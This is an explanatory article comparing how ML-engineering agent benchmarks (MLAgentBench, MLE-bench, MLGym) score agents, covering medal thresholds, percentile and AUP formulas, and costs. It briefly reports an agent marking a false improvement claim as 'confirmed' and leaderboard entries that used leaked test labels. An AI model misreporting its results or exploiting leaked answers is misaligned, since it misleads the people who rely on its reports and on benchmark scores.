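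To guard against made-up results, the scaffold made the agent list its factual claims at each step under the heading "Fact Check" and mark each as guessed or confirmed. In the run where the agent called 26.35% an improvement on 51.80%, it marked that claim as confirmed.

Logs can also show mistakes in successful runs. The agent with the faulty dropout edit reached 64.31%, a success under any reading of the rule, but it had apparently drawn a conclusion about dropout without testing it. This hardly matters to someone who wants a better image classifier, but it would matter a good deal in research, where the conclusion is often the point of the experiment. Reading logs takes time, and Huang and colleagues did it for only one fairly easy task, so their analysis cannot explain the zeros on BabyLM.

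### Time and money

MLAgentBench also records how long each run takes and how many tokens the language model reads and writes. GPT-4 agents used the fewest tokens on average and had the highest success rate. Huang and colleagues report a token saving of 119.1%, but a saving cannot exceed 100%. If they meant that the other agents used 119.1% more tokens, GPT-4 agents used a little under half as many. They attribute the lower token use to GPT-4 finishing and submitting early, though its lower limit on actions must have contributed. GPT-4 runs took longer because the model responded more slowly and the agents spent more time on experiments.

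A run cost only a few dollars, but Huang and colleagues point out that the relevant figure is the cost per run divided by the success rate. At $2 per run, a success costs about $5 for an agent that succeeds 37.5% of the time and $20 for one that succeeds 10%. These figures hold only if the user can tell which run succeeded.

Later benchmarks mostly left cost out of their main scores. An MLE-bench medal counts the same whether the agent spent one dollar or a thousand. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, plot performance against cost. They report that their small model costs less than one cent per run, and that GPT-5 in the MLAgentBench scaffold costs more than 20 times as much. The small model's figure excludes the $322.81 cost of training it, which they estimate would take 1,633 runs to recover compared with using that GPT-5 agent.

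### Is the bar too low?

A supplement to *Agent K*, a paper about an agent for Kaggle competitions, criticises MLAgentBench for using baselines that can be as weak as random prediction instead of comparing agents with an established leaderboard. It also objects that the supplied scripts steer the agent towards a particular approach. The first criticism is correct for the four tasks with random baselines. It also partly applies to CIFAR-10, where the starting model is tiny and a standard larger network would easily achieve the required improvement. A run that reaches 64% accuracy on that task adds as much to the success rate as one that reaches 95%.

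An agent could also beat the starting code just by training longer. The CIFAR-10 script passes through the training data five times, but the instructions allow the agent ten. In the published run, the 64.31% came after five passes, so extra training did not contribute. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026) rules out this advantage by running the original code with the same hardware, the same grading program and, for tasks that involve training, the same twelve-hour budget as the agent's code. Only the source code differs, so any gain must come from the agent's changes or from luck. *MLS-Bench* (2026) sets a higher standard by giving each of its 140 tasks at least three strong human-designed baselines, including the best known methods that its developers could reproduce. It also limits model size where the agent may change the model.

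*MLRC-Bench* (2025) uses a different formula, scoring an agent by how much of the gap between the baseline and the top human result it closes. If the baseline gets 92% and the best human 96%, an agent that reaches 94% has closed half the gap. Under MLAgentBench's rule, no agent could succeed from that baseline. The formula also makes it harder to score well just because the baseline is weak, since a small improvement over random guessing closes only a small part of the gap.

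These methods need more preparation, because someone has to find or reproduce strong solutions for every task. They can also take a lot of computing time: a full run of MLS-Bench takes 704.7 hours on an Nvidia H100 graphics chip. Huang and colleagues needed only a program to grade the result and a baseline to compare it with, which was a starting script or, if there was none, a random guess. Their rule could still distinguish between the agents of 2023, many of which could not reliably improve a small image classifier. It also works for tasks that have no leaderboard, such as making a program run faster, where comparing agents with people would require recruiting engineers to attempt the task.

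## MLE-bench: scoring by Kaggle medals

MLE-bench compares agents with people using Kaggle's existing records of how thousands of teams did on the same problems. Its main measure, the medal rate, is the share of an agent's attempts that would have earned a bronze, silver or gold medal on Kaggle.

### From a file of predictions to a medal

In one of the 75 competitions, the task is to estimate the probability that an online comment is insulting. Suppose an agent ends its run with a CSV file of probabilities for the 2,235 test comments. A grading program on the tester's computer checks the file's format, compares the probabilities with the hidden labels and computes the competition's metric, AUC, which in this example is 0.85.

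The program then compares that score with a saved copy of the competition's private leaderboard on Kaggle. Chan and colleagues saved these copies between May and August 2024. The insults competition had 50 teams, and with so few teams the top 10% get gold, so the agent has to do at least as well as the fifth team. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) gives the gold threshold as an AUC of 0.83321. The agent's 0.85 is higher, so it gets a gold medal. Kaggle is not involved in the scoring, and *Evolutionary Ensemble Search* (2026) warns readers not to confuse these medals with those Kaggle awards in live competitions.

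An AUC of 0.85 would be very poor in some other competitions. In a May 2022 competition on tabular data, the gold threshold was 0.99823. Averaging raw scores across competitions would therefore make no sense, but medals can be counted across them.

The rank an agent needs depends on how many teams took part. Chan and colleagues copied Kaggle's rule:

| Teams | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
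| Under 100 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
| 100 to 249 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10 teams |
| 250 to 999 | Top 100 teams | Top 50 teams | Top 10 teams, plus 0.2% of all teams |
| 1,000 or more | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 10 teams, plus 0.2% of all teams |

The extra 0.2% is rounded down, which adds one gold medal for every 500 teams. Applied to three invented competitions, the rule gives these lowest ranks for each medal:

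| Teams | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 32nd (top 40%) | 16th (top 20%) | 8th (top 10%) |
| 600 | 100th (top 17%) | 50th (top 8%) | 11th (top 1.8%) |
| 2,000 | 200th (top 10%) | 100th (top 5%) | 14th (top 0.7%) |

The medal rate is the percentage of attempts that earn any medal. A gold counts the same as a bronze, and an attempt without a valid file counts as a failure. In a single pass, each competition accounts for 1.3 percentage points of the medal rate on the full benchmark and 4.5 on MLE-bench Lite.

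Developers who run the benchmark more than once calculate the medal rate for each run and average the results. This average differs from the share of competitions in which the agent won a medal in at least one run. The agent in *ScienceFlow* (2026) had an average medal rate of 70.2% over three runs, and won at least one medal in 54 of the 75 competitions, or 72.0%.

### Is every medal equally hard to win?

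Chan and colleagues say the thresholds vary with the number of teams so that "a given medal should always reflect a similar level of achievement". The rule avoids sudden jumps, with bronze going to 99 teams out of 249, 100 out of 250, and still 100 out of 1,000. Large competitions may also attract more casual entrants, so beating 90% of a big field may be no harder than beating 60% of a small group of specialists. But the rule takes no account of how good the teams were or how close together they finished.

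*MLE-World* (2026) allows a rough test. Six versions of an agent made three attempts each at 17 of the Lite competitions. In the insults competition, 17 of the 18 submissions earned gold, more than half of all the golds the agents won. A similar competition on toxic comments had 4,539 teams, and none of the 18 submissions earned a medal. Depending on the version, the agents beat an average of 81% to 100% of the teams in the first competition and 7% to 21% in the second.

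A different medal rule would have made little difference. Agents near the top of the insults leaderboard would have won medals under almost any rule, and agents that beat at most a fifth of the field would have won none. The two fields differed in strength, so a gold for detecting insults is a much smaller achievement than a gold for detecting toxic comments. But medals are not always easy to win in a small field. A competition on recognising birds from recordings had 81 teams and gave medals down to the top 40%, yet again none of the 18 submissions won one.

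Medals adjust to how much progress is possible in each competition, which is a clear advantage over a fixed target such as MLAgentBench's 10% improvement. In one competition, 1,688 teams predicted which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer. People's preferences are hard to predict, and *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* lists an error of 1.096 for a submission with no skill and 0.984 at the gold threshold. Cutting the no-skill error by 10% would give 0.986, just short of gold. In the insults competition, a 10% improvement on random guessing would give an AUC of 0.55, far below the gold threshold.

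So the claim that medals reflect similar achievements is at best roughly true on average. Some of the unevenness probably cancels out across 75 competitions, but it matters a lot when an agent wins only a few medals.

### What a threshold discards

In the hypothetical competition with 600 teams, an agent that places 100th adds as much to the medal rate as one that places first. An agent that places 101st adds nothing, the same as one whose code never ran.

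A tiny difference in score can decide whether an agent wins a medal. In a competition on spotting cacti in aerial photographs, 150 of the 1,221 teams had a perfect AUC of 1.0. Bronze goes to the top 122, so an agent needs a perfect score to win a medal. *MLE-World* notes that a submission scoring 0.99996 beats 87.7% of the teams but wins no medal. Chen and colleagues looked at the published runs of MARS, another agent, in a competition on eye disease. Its score stayed at 0.9194 for several hours, 0.0002 short of a silver medal, and reached the silver threshold after about 11 hours.

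In their repository, Chan and colleagues list three competitions with "crowded" leaderboards, where the top score is barely better than the median. In these competitions, ordinary variation between training runs could decide whether an agent gets a medal. All three are in MLE-bench Lite, where they make up 14% of the competitions, compared with 4% in the full benchmark.

Medal counts also miss progress among weaker agents. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) describes small models that win medals in only one or two competitions, always the same ones, so their medal count stays flat however much they improve on the rest. In *MLE-World*, four of the six agent versions each won 11 medals in 51 attempts, although the average share of teams they beat ranged from 36.9% to 47.2%. The version that beat the fewest teams on average won twice as many golds as the one that beat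 the most.

Chan and colleagues wanted a difficult target, and they point out that only nine people have ever won medals in more than 75 Kaggle competitions. A threshold has some appeal for their purposes, because someone worried about automated AI research cares more about whether an agent can match skilled engineers than whether it has gone from terrible to mediocre. But a bronze counts as much as a gold, so the score doesn't distinguish even between medal-winning results. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, their own agent won medals in 70.7% of competitions within 24 hours and golds in 24.0%. MARS+, another agent, won medals in fewer competitions (62.7%) but golds in more (33.8%).

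### Other scores from the same leaderboards

The above-median rate is the share of attempts that beat the middle team on the leaderboard. This is easier than winning a medal, and like the medal rate, it depends on which competitions are chosen. Weco AI, which built the AIDE scaffold, said that AIDE beat more than half of human competitors on Kaggle problems the company had selected. Chan and colleagues found that AIDE, with the best models available when Weco announced this, would have beaten the median in only about 10% of MLE-bench competitions.

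Two agents can have the same above-median rate and very different medal rates. In the MLE-bench Lite results listed in *MARS* (2026), ML-Master with DeepSeek-R1 and R&D-Agent with GPT-5 both beat the median in 74.2% of attempts, but ML-Master won medals in 48.5% and R&D-Agent in 68.2%.

Percentile rank avoids a single cut-off. *AIRA_2* (2026) defines it as

P = 100 × (N − R) / (N − 1)

where N is the number of entries and R is the agent's rank. First place gives 100 and last place gives 0. In the field of 600, the last bronze medallist, in 100th place, has a percentile rank of 83.47, and the team in 101st place has 83.31. One lost place now costs about a sixth of a point instead of the whole medal. The formula also shows how much the bronze threshold varies, from a percentile rank of 61 with 80 teams to 90 with 2,000.

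*AIRA_2* and *MLE-World* both use percentiles as their main measure. Percentiles also have a weakness, because a small gain moves an agent past many teams when their scores are nearly the same. In a competition on converting written English into its spoken form, an accuracy of 0.964 is at the 6th percentile and 0.990 is at the 47th.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, used the scores themselves. Their system, MLE-Ideator, has one language model that writes the code and a second that it can ask for ideas. They placed each result on a scale between the worst and best human scores:

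score = max(0, 100 × (agent − worst human) / (best human − worst human))

An agent that does worse than every human gets 0, and one that matches the winner gets 100. The formula has no upper limit, so an agent that beats the winner gets more than 100.

The invented leaf competition had 1,200 teams, and the last bronze medallist got 91% accuracy. Suppose that the worst team got 10%, the median team 88% and the winner 95%. Four agents might then score as follows:

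| Accuracy | Rank | Medal | Above median? | Percentile rank | Human-normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66.0% | 1,140th | None | No | 5 | 66 |
| 90.9% | 132nd | None | Yes | 89 | 95 |
| 91.0% | 120th | Bronze | Yes | 90 | 95 |
| 94.9% | 3rd | Gold | Yes | 99.8 | 99.9 |

One very poor entry sets the bottom of the scale, so the agent with 66% accuracy gets a respectable human-normalised score even though 95% of the teams beat it. The effect is stronger when the metric is an error with no upper limit. If the winner's error is 2 and a faulty submission has an error of 1,000, an agent with an error of 50 gets a score of 95, even though its error is 25 times the winner's.

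Zhang and colleagues ran each agent three times per competition and reported both the average and the best score. They left failed runs out of the average unless all three failed, so an agent that scores 80 once and fails twice averages 80. On 51 low- and medium-complexity competitions, with an hour for each, adding the second model raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average human-normalised score from 50.6 to 58.5. AIDE with the same model scored 50.7. In Chan and colleagues' tests, which allowed 24 hours per competition and included harder ones, AIDE with Claude 3.5 Sonnet won medals in only 7.6% of attempts, so an agent can evidently average about 50 on the human-normalised score and still win very few medals.

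Chen and colleagues measure near misses with another formula, which divides an agent's distance from the bronze threshold by the distance between that threshold and the median. This gap is 0 at the bronze threshold, 1 at the median and negative for agents that do better than bronze. In the leaf competition, the agent with 90.9% accuracy would have a gap of 0.03 and the one with 66% a gap of 8.3. On a crowded leaderboard the divisor is close to zero, so small differences between agents' scores produce very large differences in the gap.

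### How fair is the comparison with people?

Chan and colleagues had to rebuild most of the test sets, so agents and people usually faced different examples. They still expect the scores to be comparable, "especially on average", and report that both the sample submissions and the "gold submissions" gave results consistent with the human leaderboards. These checks are evidence that the new test sets are not much easier or harder overall, but scores on very small test sets are still imprecise.

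In three competitions, the test set is so small that a medal depends partly on which examples ended up in it. The kidney tissue competition has three test images, so one easy image may raise the average score enough for the agent to cross a threshold it would otherwise miss. The ancient scrolls competition has only one test sample. The test set for cleaning up scanned documents has about 29 pages, while the original had 72.

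Rebuilding the test sets also introduced a few errors. According to the repository, the test set for one competition on recognising spoken commands contains many more kinds of label than it should. The same speakers appear in its training and test data, which probably makes the task easier. Chan and colleagues have put off fixing such problems until a second version of the benchmark, because changes now would mean new results couldn't be compared with those already on the leaderboard.

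Agents also have newer tools than the people they are compared with. In *MLExpert*, a paper from October 2026, an agent fine-tuned an audio transformer for the 2013 bird competition and reached an AUC of 0.964, above the gold threshold of 0.935. The 2013 entrants could not have used a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, because researchers only introduced it in 2017.

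Chan and colleagues acknowledge this advantage. To account for it, they based the complexity ratings on today's engineers, and they say they may have to update the ratings as tools improve. The ratings help readers see which competitions have become easy, but they don't change the medal thresholds. In their 2024 results, the agents won medals in competitions that ended between 2013 and 2022 and struggled with later ones. This pattern is consistent with newer tools helping, although the later competitions were often harder too.

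Other differences favoured the human competitors, who had weeks or months to work, feedback from a public leaderboard and often more training data. It is hard to say which side gains more overall, and this surely varies by competition.

*When Agents Train Algorithms*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also objects that an agent's medal rate is not comparable with a person's, because MLE-bench applies the medal rule to all 75 competitions, including types for which Kaggle gives no medals. It notes that Chan and colleagues published no separate rate for the competitions that did award medals. The objection is fair, because although an agent that would have placed tenth still beat everyone ranked below it, those people may have put in less effort with no medal to win. A separate rate would show how much the missing medals matter.

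Chan and colleagues compare o1-preview with Kaggle Grandmasters. The Grandmaster title requires five gold medals, and o1-preview averaged seven per pass through the benchmark. The researchers acknowledge that some of the competitions awarded no medals, that the data and grading differ slightly from Kaggle's, and that the agent often had newer technology than the original competitors. Given these differences, the result shows that the agent could reach gold-level scores on some old problems, but not that it would have earned the title.

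A team picked at random from a Kaggle leaderboard has about a 50% chance of being in the top half and a 10% to 40% chance of a medal, depending on how many teams entered. In 2024, o1-preview with AIDE beat the median in 29.4% of attempts and won medals in 16.9%. It did worse than a typical team in most competitions but very well in a few, and more than half of its medals were gold.

### Medal rates from 2024 to 2026

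In the 2024 experiments, o1-preview won medals in 16.9% of competitions, almost double GPT-4o's 8.7% in the same scaffold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 7.6% and Llama 3.1 405B got 3.0%. Even o1-preview won no medals in object detection, image segmentation or forecasting.

Chan and colleagues keep a public leaderboard in the benchmark's repository, with separate columns for each complexity level. The figures below are medal rates in per cent. Those for the 2024 agents differ slightly from the paper's.

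| Date | Agent and model | Hours | Lite (22) | Medium (38) | High (15) | All (75) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | AIDE, GPT-4o | 24 | 18.6 | 3.1 | 8.2 | 8.6 |
| October 2024 | AIDE, o1-preview | 24 | 35.9 | 8.5 | 11.7 | 17.1 |
| May 2025 | AIRA-dojo, o3 | 24 | 55.0 | 22.0 | 21.7 | 31.6 |
| October 2025 | Famou-Agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | 62.1 | 36.8 | 33.3 | 43.6 |
| December 2025 | Famou-Agent 2.0, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | 75.8 | 57.9 | 40.0 | 59.6 |
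| February 2026 | MLEvolve, Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 12 | 80.3 | 57.9 | 42.2 | 61.3 |

The table leaves out two entries from February 2026 whose developers said their agents used leaked test labels. One of them, Disarray, has the highest score on the leaderboard, 77.8%.

Both the models and the scaffolds changed over this period, so the table doesn't show how much of the rise came from better models. The two Famou-Agent entries list the same model, yet the medal rate rose by 16 points in under three months. Between o1-preview and MLEvolve, the medal rate slightly more than doubled on Lite but rose almost sevenfold at medium complexity, so the Lite scores alone miss much of the progress.

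By late 2026, several agents had won medals in about 70% of the 75 competitions. *ScienceFlow* reported 70.2% in August, and Chen and colleagues list AIBuildAI-2, based on Claude Opus 4.7, at 70.7%. Their own agent, run once at each time limit, won 53 medals (70.7%) with 24 hours per competition and 57 (76.0%) with 48. Although the longer run won more medals, both runs beat the median team in 63 competitions.

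Current technology could probably score higher than this. Chen and colleagues' agent wrote its code with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which they call lightweight, under the direction of a larger model. Even with 48 hours, the agent did not beat the median in 12 competitions, but a stronger model might do better in some of them.

### MLExpert and the Lite scores of recent models

Most of the agents in the table rely on elaborate scaffolds. In *MLExpert*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) instead trained a fairly small language model to do the work with less outside direction. The model is based on a version of Qwen3.6 that has 35 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion at a time. On MLE-bench Lite, with 12 hours per competition, it won medals in 37.9% of attempts.

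Training on general examples of coding and tool use raised the medal rate to 47.0%. Du and colleagues then trained the model on machine learning and scientific runs by larger models, which raised the rate to 62.1%. Reinforcement learning, with a reward after each experiment the model ran, then raised it to 72.7%. They removed competitions that overlap with MLE-bench from the training tasks.

The rewards in the last stage were based on medal thresholds. Gold earned 2.0 points, silver or bronze 1.0, and a valid submission without a medal −0.4. Code that failed because of the model's mistakes earned −1.0. Alone, these rewards would have the same drawback as the medal rate, because an improvement that crossed no threshold would not change the reward. Du and colleagues therefore added 0.2 when a submission was better than the previous one and subtracted 0.2 when it was worse. Without this adjustment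 the medal rate was 66.7%, six points lower, but that gap is only slightly more than one competition out of 22.

They also tested larger models, both in their own scaffold and in general-purpose coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex. All of these medal rates are for MLE-bench Lite:

| Model | MLExpert scaffold | General coding tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 (35 billion parameters, before training) | 37.9% | 42.4% (Claude Code) |
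| MLExpert | 72.7% | 69.7% (Claude Code) |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.7% | 68.2% (Codex) |
| Kimi-K3 | 72.7% | 72.7% (Claude Code) |
| GLM-5.3 | 72.7% | 77.3% (Claude Code) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 77.3% | 72.7% (Codex) |

The gain from training is large in both columns, so it does not depend on Du and colleagues' own scaffold. The order of the larger models is much less certain, because each of their figures comes from a single pass through the 22 competitions. A rate of 77.3% is 17 medals, and 72.7% is 16. GLM-5.3 won one more medal in Claude Code than in the MLExpert scaffold, and GPT-5.6 Sol won one fewer in Codex than in MLExpert, but a lucky or unlucky result in one competition could explain either difference.

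New testers may also find it hard to reproduce these results exactly. According to *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, Kaggle has permanently closed two of the 22 Lite competitions, one on insults and one on whale calls, and their official data downloads are no longer available.

GLM-5.3's 77.3% can't be compared directly with the 76.0% of Chen and colleagues' agent, because the first figure is for Lite and the second is for all 75 competitions. MLEvolve got 80.3% on Lite and 61.3% on all 75. If GLM-5.3 had a similar gap, its score on all 75 would be below 60%.

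## MLGym: scoring agents against one another

MLGym scores each agent by how close it comes to the best agent in the comparison. It has no human leaderboard and no fixed target for improvement. In 2025, Nathani and colleagues tested five language models in the same scaffold, with four runs per task. The table shows each model's best attempt, meaning the best score it got at any point in those runs.

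| Task | Metric | Starting code | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 0.497 | 0.548 | 0.733 | 0.895 | 0.840 | 0.857 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Accuracy | 0.783 | 0.876 | 0.927 | 0.945 | 0.916 | 0.920 |
| Sentence pairs | Accuracy | 0.525 | 0.777 | 0.819 | 0.830 | 0.838 | 0.836 |
| House prices | R² | 0.880 | 0.908 | 0.895 | 0.921 | 0.914 | 0.931 |
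| Photo captions | BLEU | 0.279 | 0.294 | 0.176 | 0.298 | 0.131 | 0.135 |
| Language modelling | Loss (lower is better) | 4.673 | none | 4.361 | 4.476 | 4.166 | 3.966 |
| 3-SAT | Seconds (lower is better) | 16.158 | 13.793 | 13.676 | 15.728 | 14.360 | 13.652 |
| Breakout | Points | 48.8 | 58.9 | none | 35.0 | 71.4 | 63.5 |
| Mountain car | Reward | 33.8 | 18.7 | −215.8 | 36.3 | 92.5 | 96.3 |
| Maze | Reward | 15.7 | 26.7 | 7.8 | 48.6 | 27.9 | 35.0 |
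| Prisoner's dilemma | Payoff | 2.372 | 2.632 | 2.600 | 2.567 | 2.630 | 2.629 |
| Battle of the sexes | Payoff | 1.023 | 1.261 | 1.149 | 1.442 | 1.443 | 1.444 |
| Colonel Blotto | Payoff | −0.248 | 0.043 | 0.047 | 0.576 | 0.249 | 0.248 |

R² is the share of price variation that a model explains, and BLEU measures how closely a caption's wording matches captions written by people. "None" means the agent never produced a valid solution.

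Averaging the scores in each column would give a meaningless number. Gemini beat o1-preview by 7.9 points in Breakout, and Claude beat o1-preview by 0.038 on CIFAR-10. The Breakout lead would count about 200 times as much, only because Breakout scores run into the dozens and accuracy cannot exceed 1. An agent would also get a higher average for writing a slower 3-SAT solver.

Averaging ranks removes the units but also discards the size of each gap between agents. In the battle of the sexes game, o1-preview, Gemini and Claude rank first, second and third with payoffs of 1.444, 1.443 and 1.442. Nathani and colleagues object that average ranks penalise agents that solve a task about as well as the others.

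### From a ratio to an area

The first step of their method is to divide each agent's result by the best result on the same task, or the other way round, so that a larger ratio is always worse:

r = agent's score / lowest score of any agent (if lower is better)

r = highest score of any agent / agent's score (if higher is better)

The best agent on a task has a ratio of 1. On CIFAR-10, o1-preview's ratio is 0.895 / 0.857 = 1.04. On Colonel Blotto, it is 0.576 / 0.248 = 2.32.

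The second step is to draw a performance profile, a type of curve that Elizabeth Dolan and Jorge Moré introduced in 2002 to compare optimisation programs. Its height is

ρ(τ) = number of tasks where log₁₀ r ≤ τ / number of tasks

The tolerance τ is on a logarithmic scale. At τ = 0 a task counts only if the agent equals the best score, at τ = 0.3 it counts if the agent is within a factor of about 2, and at τ = 1 within a factor of 10. For the three strongest models, the scores above give these numbers of tasks out of 13:

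| Within this factor of the best | o1-preview | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best or tied) | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 1.05 | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| 1.15 | 11 | 10 | 11 |
| 1.5 | 12 | 11 | 11 |
| 2 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2.5 | 13 | 12 | 13 |
| 3 | 13 | 13 | 13 |

Claude and o1-preview each won five tasks and came within 5% of the best on nine. Claude fell further behind on some of the others, especially the mountain car task, where its ratio was 2.65.

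The last step turns the curve into a single number, the area under the profile, or AUP. *Measuring Data Science Automation* (2025), a survey of benchmarks, describes it as how closely an agent matches the best performer on each task, averaged over a range of tolerances. Nathani and colleagues print the formula as

AUP = ∫ ρ(τ) dτ, from τ = 1 to τ = τ_max

where τ_max is the smallest tolerance at which every agent's curve has reached its full height of 1.

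The area is easier to understand as a stack of 13 strips, one per task. Each strip is 1/13 high and runs from the agent's log₁₀ r on that task to the end of the scale. If the scale begins at 0, the sum of the strips is

AUP = τ_max − average of log₁₀ r over all tasks

For o1-preview, the 13 logarithms add up to 0.641, so their average is 0.049.

The lower limit of 1 in the printed formula must be a mistake. The logarithm of the best possible ratio is 0, and the largest logarithm in the best-attempt results is Llama's 1.127 on Colonel Blotto. Integrating from 1 to 1.127 would ignore nearly every difference between the agents and give o1-preview, Claude and Gemini the same score of 0.127, but their published AUPs are 1.150, 1.142 and 1.140. Integrating from 0 to about 1.199 reproduces all the published AUPs to within about 0.001. In evaluma's *Performance Profiles*, a guide to a software package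 that computes the same measure, the integral starts at a ratio of 1, whose logarithm is 0. Nathani and colleagues probably kept the 1 when they changed the scale to logarithms. The upper limit of about 1.199 is also slightly higher than their definition implies, but this adds the same amount to every agent's score.

### How one game outweighs an accuracy gap

The logarithms show where o1-preview lost ground:

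| Task | Ratio | log₁₀ of ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Colonel Blotto | 2.32 | 0.366 |
| Maze | 1.39 | 0.142 |
| Breakout | 1.12 | 0.051 |
| Photo captions | 1.12 | 0.050 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.04 | 0.019 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1.03 | 0.012 |
| Other seven tasks together | | 0.002 |

Colonel Blotto accounts for 57% of the total. The gap on that game lowers o1-preview's score as much as 19 gaps like the one on CIFAR-10 would.

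Part of the reason is the payoff scale's zero point, which is arbitrary. The published scores would fit a scale on which a win in Colonel Blotto is worth 1 and a loss −1. On that scale, if there were no draws, Claude's strategy won about 79% of its games and o1-preview's about 62%. Adding 1 to every payoff, so that a loss is worth 0 and a win 2, would leave the game and the best strategies unchanged but reduce the ratio between the two agents' scores from 2.32 to 1.576 / 1.248 = 1.26. Gemini's AUP would rise from 1.140 to about 1.160, while Claude's would stay at 1.142, so Gemini would take second place from Claude.

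The same problem affects ordinary metrics. On CIFAR-10, o1-preview's accuracy was within 4% of Claude's, but its error rate was 14.3% against Claude's 10.5%, a ratio of 1.36. Scoring by error rate would penalise o1-preview seven times as much for the gap. For language modelling, Nathani and colleagues name perplexity as the metric but report the loss, which is usually the natural logarithm of perplexity. Gemini trails o1-preview by a factor of 1.05 in loss and 1.22 in perplexity.

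A ratio removes the unit of measurement, such as seconds or minutes, but still depends on where the metric puts zero and whether it counts successes or errors. MLAgentBench's 10% rule also depends on both, but under that rule each task counts only as a success or a failure. In an AUP, one task with an unfortunate scale can outweigh several others.

### Agents that fail or do worse than the starting code

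An agent with no valid solution has no score to divide. In the original method, as the *Performance Profile Benchmarking Tool* (2024) explains, a program that fails usually gets an infinite ratio, so its curve never reaches full height. MLGym needs every curve to reach 1, because that is where the area ends. Nathani and colleagues therefore label an agent "infeasible" on a task if it produces nothing valid or does not beat the starting code, and give it the ratio

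r = 1.05 × ratio of the starting code

This rule counts the agent as 5% worse than the starting code, however badly it did. GPT-4o scored −215.8 on the mountain car task, which would otherwise give a negative ratio, and negative numbers have no logarithm. Under the rule, its ratio is 2.99. Llama gets the same ratio, although its score of 18.7 was much closer to the starting code's 33.8.

The penalty for failing is small on tasks where no agent improved much on the starting code. The best captioning agent raised the BLEU score only from 0.279 to 0.298, so the starting code's ratio is 1.07 and a failed agent's is 1.12. The captions from o1-preview scored 0.135, less than half the starting code's score. On Colonel Blotto, o1-preview turned a losing strategy with a payoff of −0.248 into a winning one with 0.248. It still lost seven times as much AUP on the game as on captioning, because Claude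 did even better at the game and no agent did much better than the starting code at captioning.

The rule does not work for Colonel Blotto. The starting code has a negative payoff, so its ratio is 0.576 / −0.248 = −2.32, and multiplying by 1.05 gives −2.44. This did not matter in 2025, since all five models beat the starting code and had positive payoffs, but it can easily matter for a weaker agent. In *ML-AutoResearch*, the small model Qwen2.5-3B got −0.243, just above the starting code, so it is feasible under the rule, but the formula gives no usable ratio for it. The evaluma software rejects zero and negative scores, and the *Performance Profile Benchmarking Tool* suggests adding a small amount when the best score could be zero. Adding a constant would also solve the problem for Colonel Blotto, but its size would affect the ranking, as the example with 1 added to each payoff shows.

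### The 2025 ranking and its cost

| Model | AUP, best attempts | AUP, best submissions | Tasks where its best attempt beat the starting code | Language model cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 1.150 | 1.176 | 12 of 13 | $9.18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.142 | 1.135 | 12 | $2.31 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.140 | 1.125 | 12 | $0.36 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.015 | 1.039 | 11 | $1.07 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 1.029 | 9 | $0.69 |

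At the average token counts and prices that Nathani and colleagues list, all 52 runs (13 tasks, four runs each) would cost about $477 with o1-preview and $19 with Gemini. These figures exclude the cost of the computers that trained the models. Most of the difference comes from price, but o1-preview also generated about 37 times as many tokens as Gemini.

Nathani and colleagues conclude that Gemini offered the best balance, with 99% of o1-preview's AUP at about a ninth of the cost. Their own token counts and prices give a cost of about a twenty-fifth, which strengthens their case. But the 99% figure makes the two models look more similar than they were. GPT-4o failed to beat the starting code on four tasks and still has 87% of o1-preview's AUP, because most of each score comes from the length of the scale.

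Differences between AUPs are more informative. The 0.008 lead of o1-preview over Claude means that its results were on average (geometric mean) 1.8% better per task. Its 0.150 lead over GPT-4o corresponds to 41%. The order of the top three models is uncertain because there were four runs per task and one game has so much influence, but the gap between them and the other two is fairly clear.

As a check, Nathani and colleagues also ranked the models by Borda count, which gives an agent points on each task for every competitor it beats. They report that this ranking agrees with the AUP ranking, but the two agree only on first place and on which models make up the top three and the bottom two. On best attempts, the Borda count puts Gemini second and Claude third, while AUP reverses them. The published rankings cover only 11 of the 13 tasks, leaving out the captions and sentence pairs. On all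 13, Gemini and Claude would tie for second place.

Judging by the rise in MLE-bench medal rates since 2024, these five models are all well behind those of late 2026. A current agent would very likely beat most of the scores in the first table, although the payoffs in the games have an upper limit.

### A score that depends on the field

An agent's AUP can change when other agents are added or removed. With the five models of 2025, Nathani and colleagues' definition ends the scale at 1.127, which would give o1-preview an AUP of 1.08. Without Llama and GPT-4o, the largest remaining ratio would have been Claude's 2.65 on the mountain car task. The scale would then have ended at 0.424, and o1-preview would have scored only 0.37 with the same results. For this reason, evaluma includes a warning against comparing AUPs from different sets of agents.

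The warning also applies to rankings. In evaluma's example, model A is the strongest, model C beats it on three of eight datasets, and model B is always decent but never the best. C ranks above B by number of datasets won. If A is removed, B wins five datasets and C wins three, so B ranks above C. The guide recommends removing the top model to check whether the others stay in the same order.

This reversal affects the left end of the curve, where only wins count. It cannot change the AUP order if the area covers all the ratios. When the best score on a task changes, the logarithm of every agent's ratio on that task shifts by the same amount, so the differences between the agents' averages stay the same. In the example with three models, o1-preview's lead over Claude is still 0.008. Comparing AUP differences within one set of agents is therefore safer than it may seem, but comparing the AUPs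 themselves across papers is not.

MLGym reports one AUP for best submissions and another for best attempts, which together show how AUP can mislead. A best submission is the best of an agent's four final answers, so it can never be better than the agent's best attempt. Nathani and colleagues describe the AUP for best attempts as an indication of a model's ceiling, yet three of the five models, including o1-preview, have a higher AUP for submissions than for attempts.

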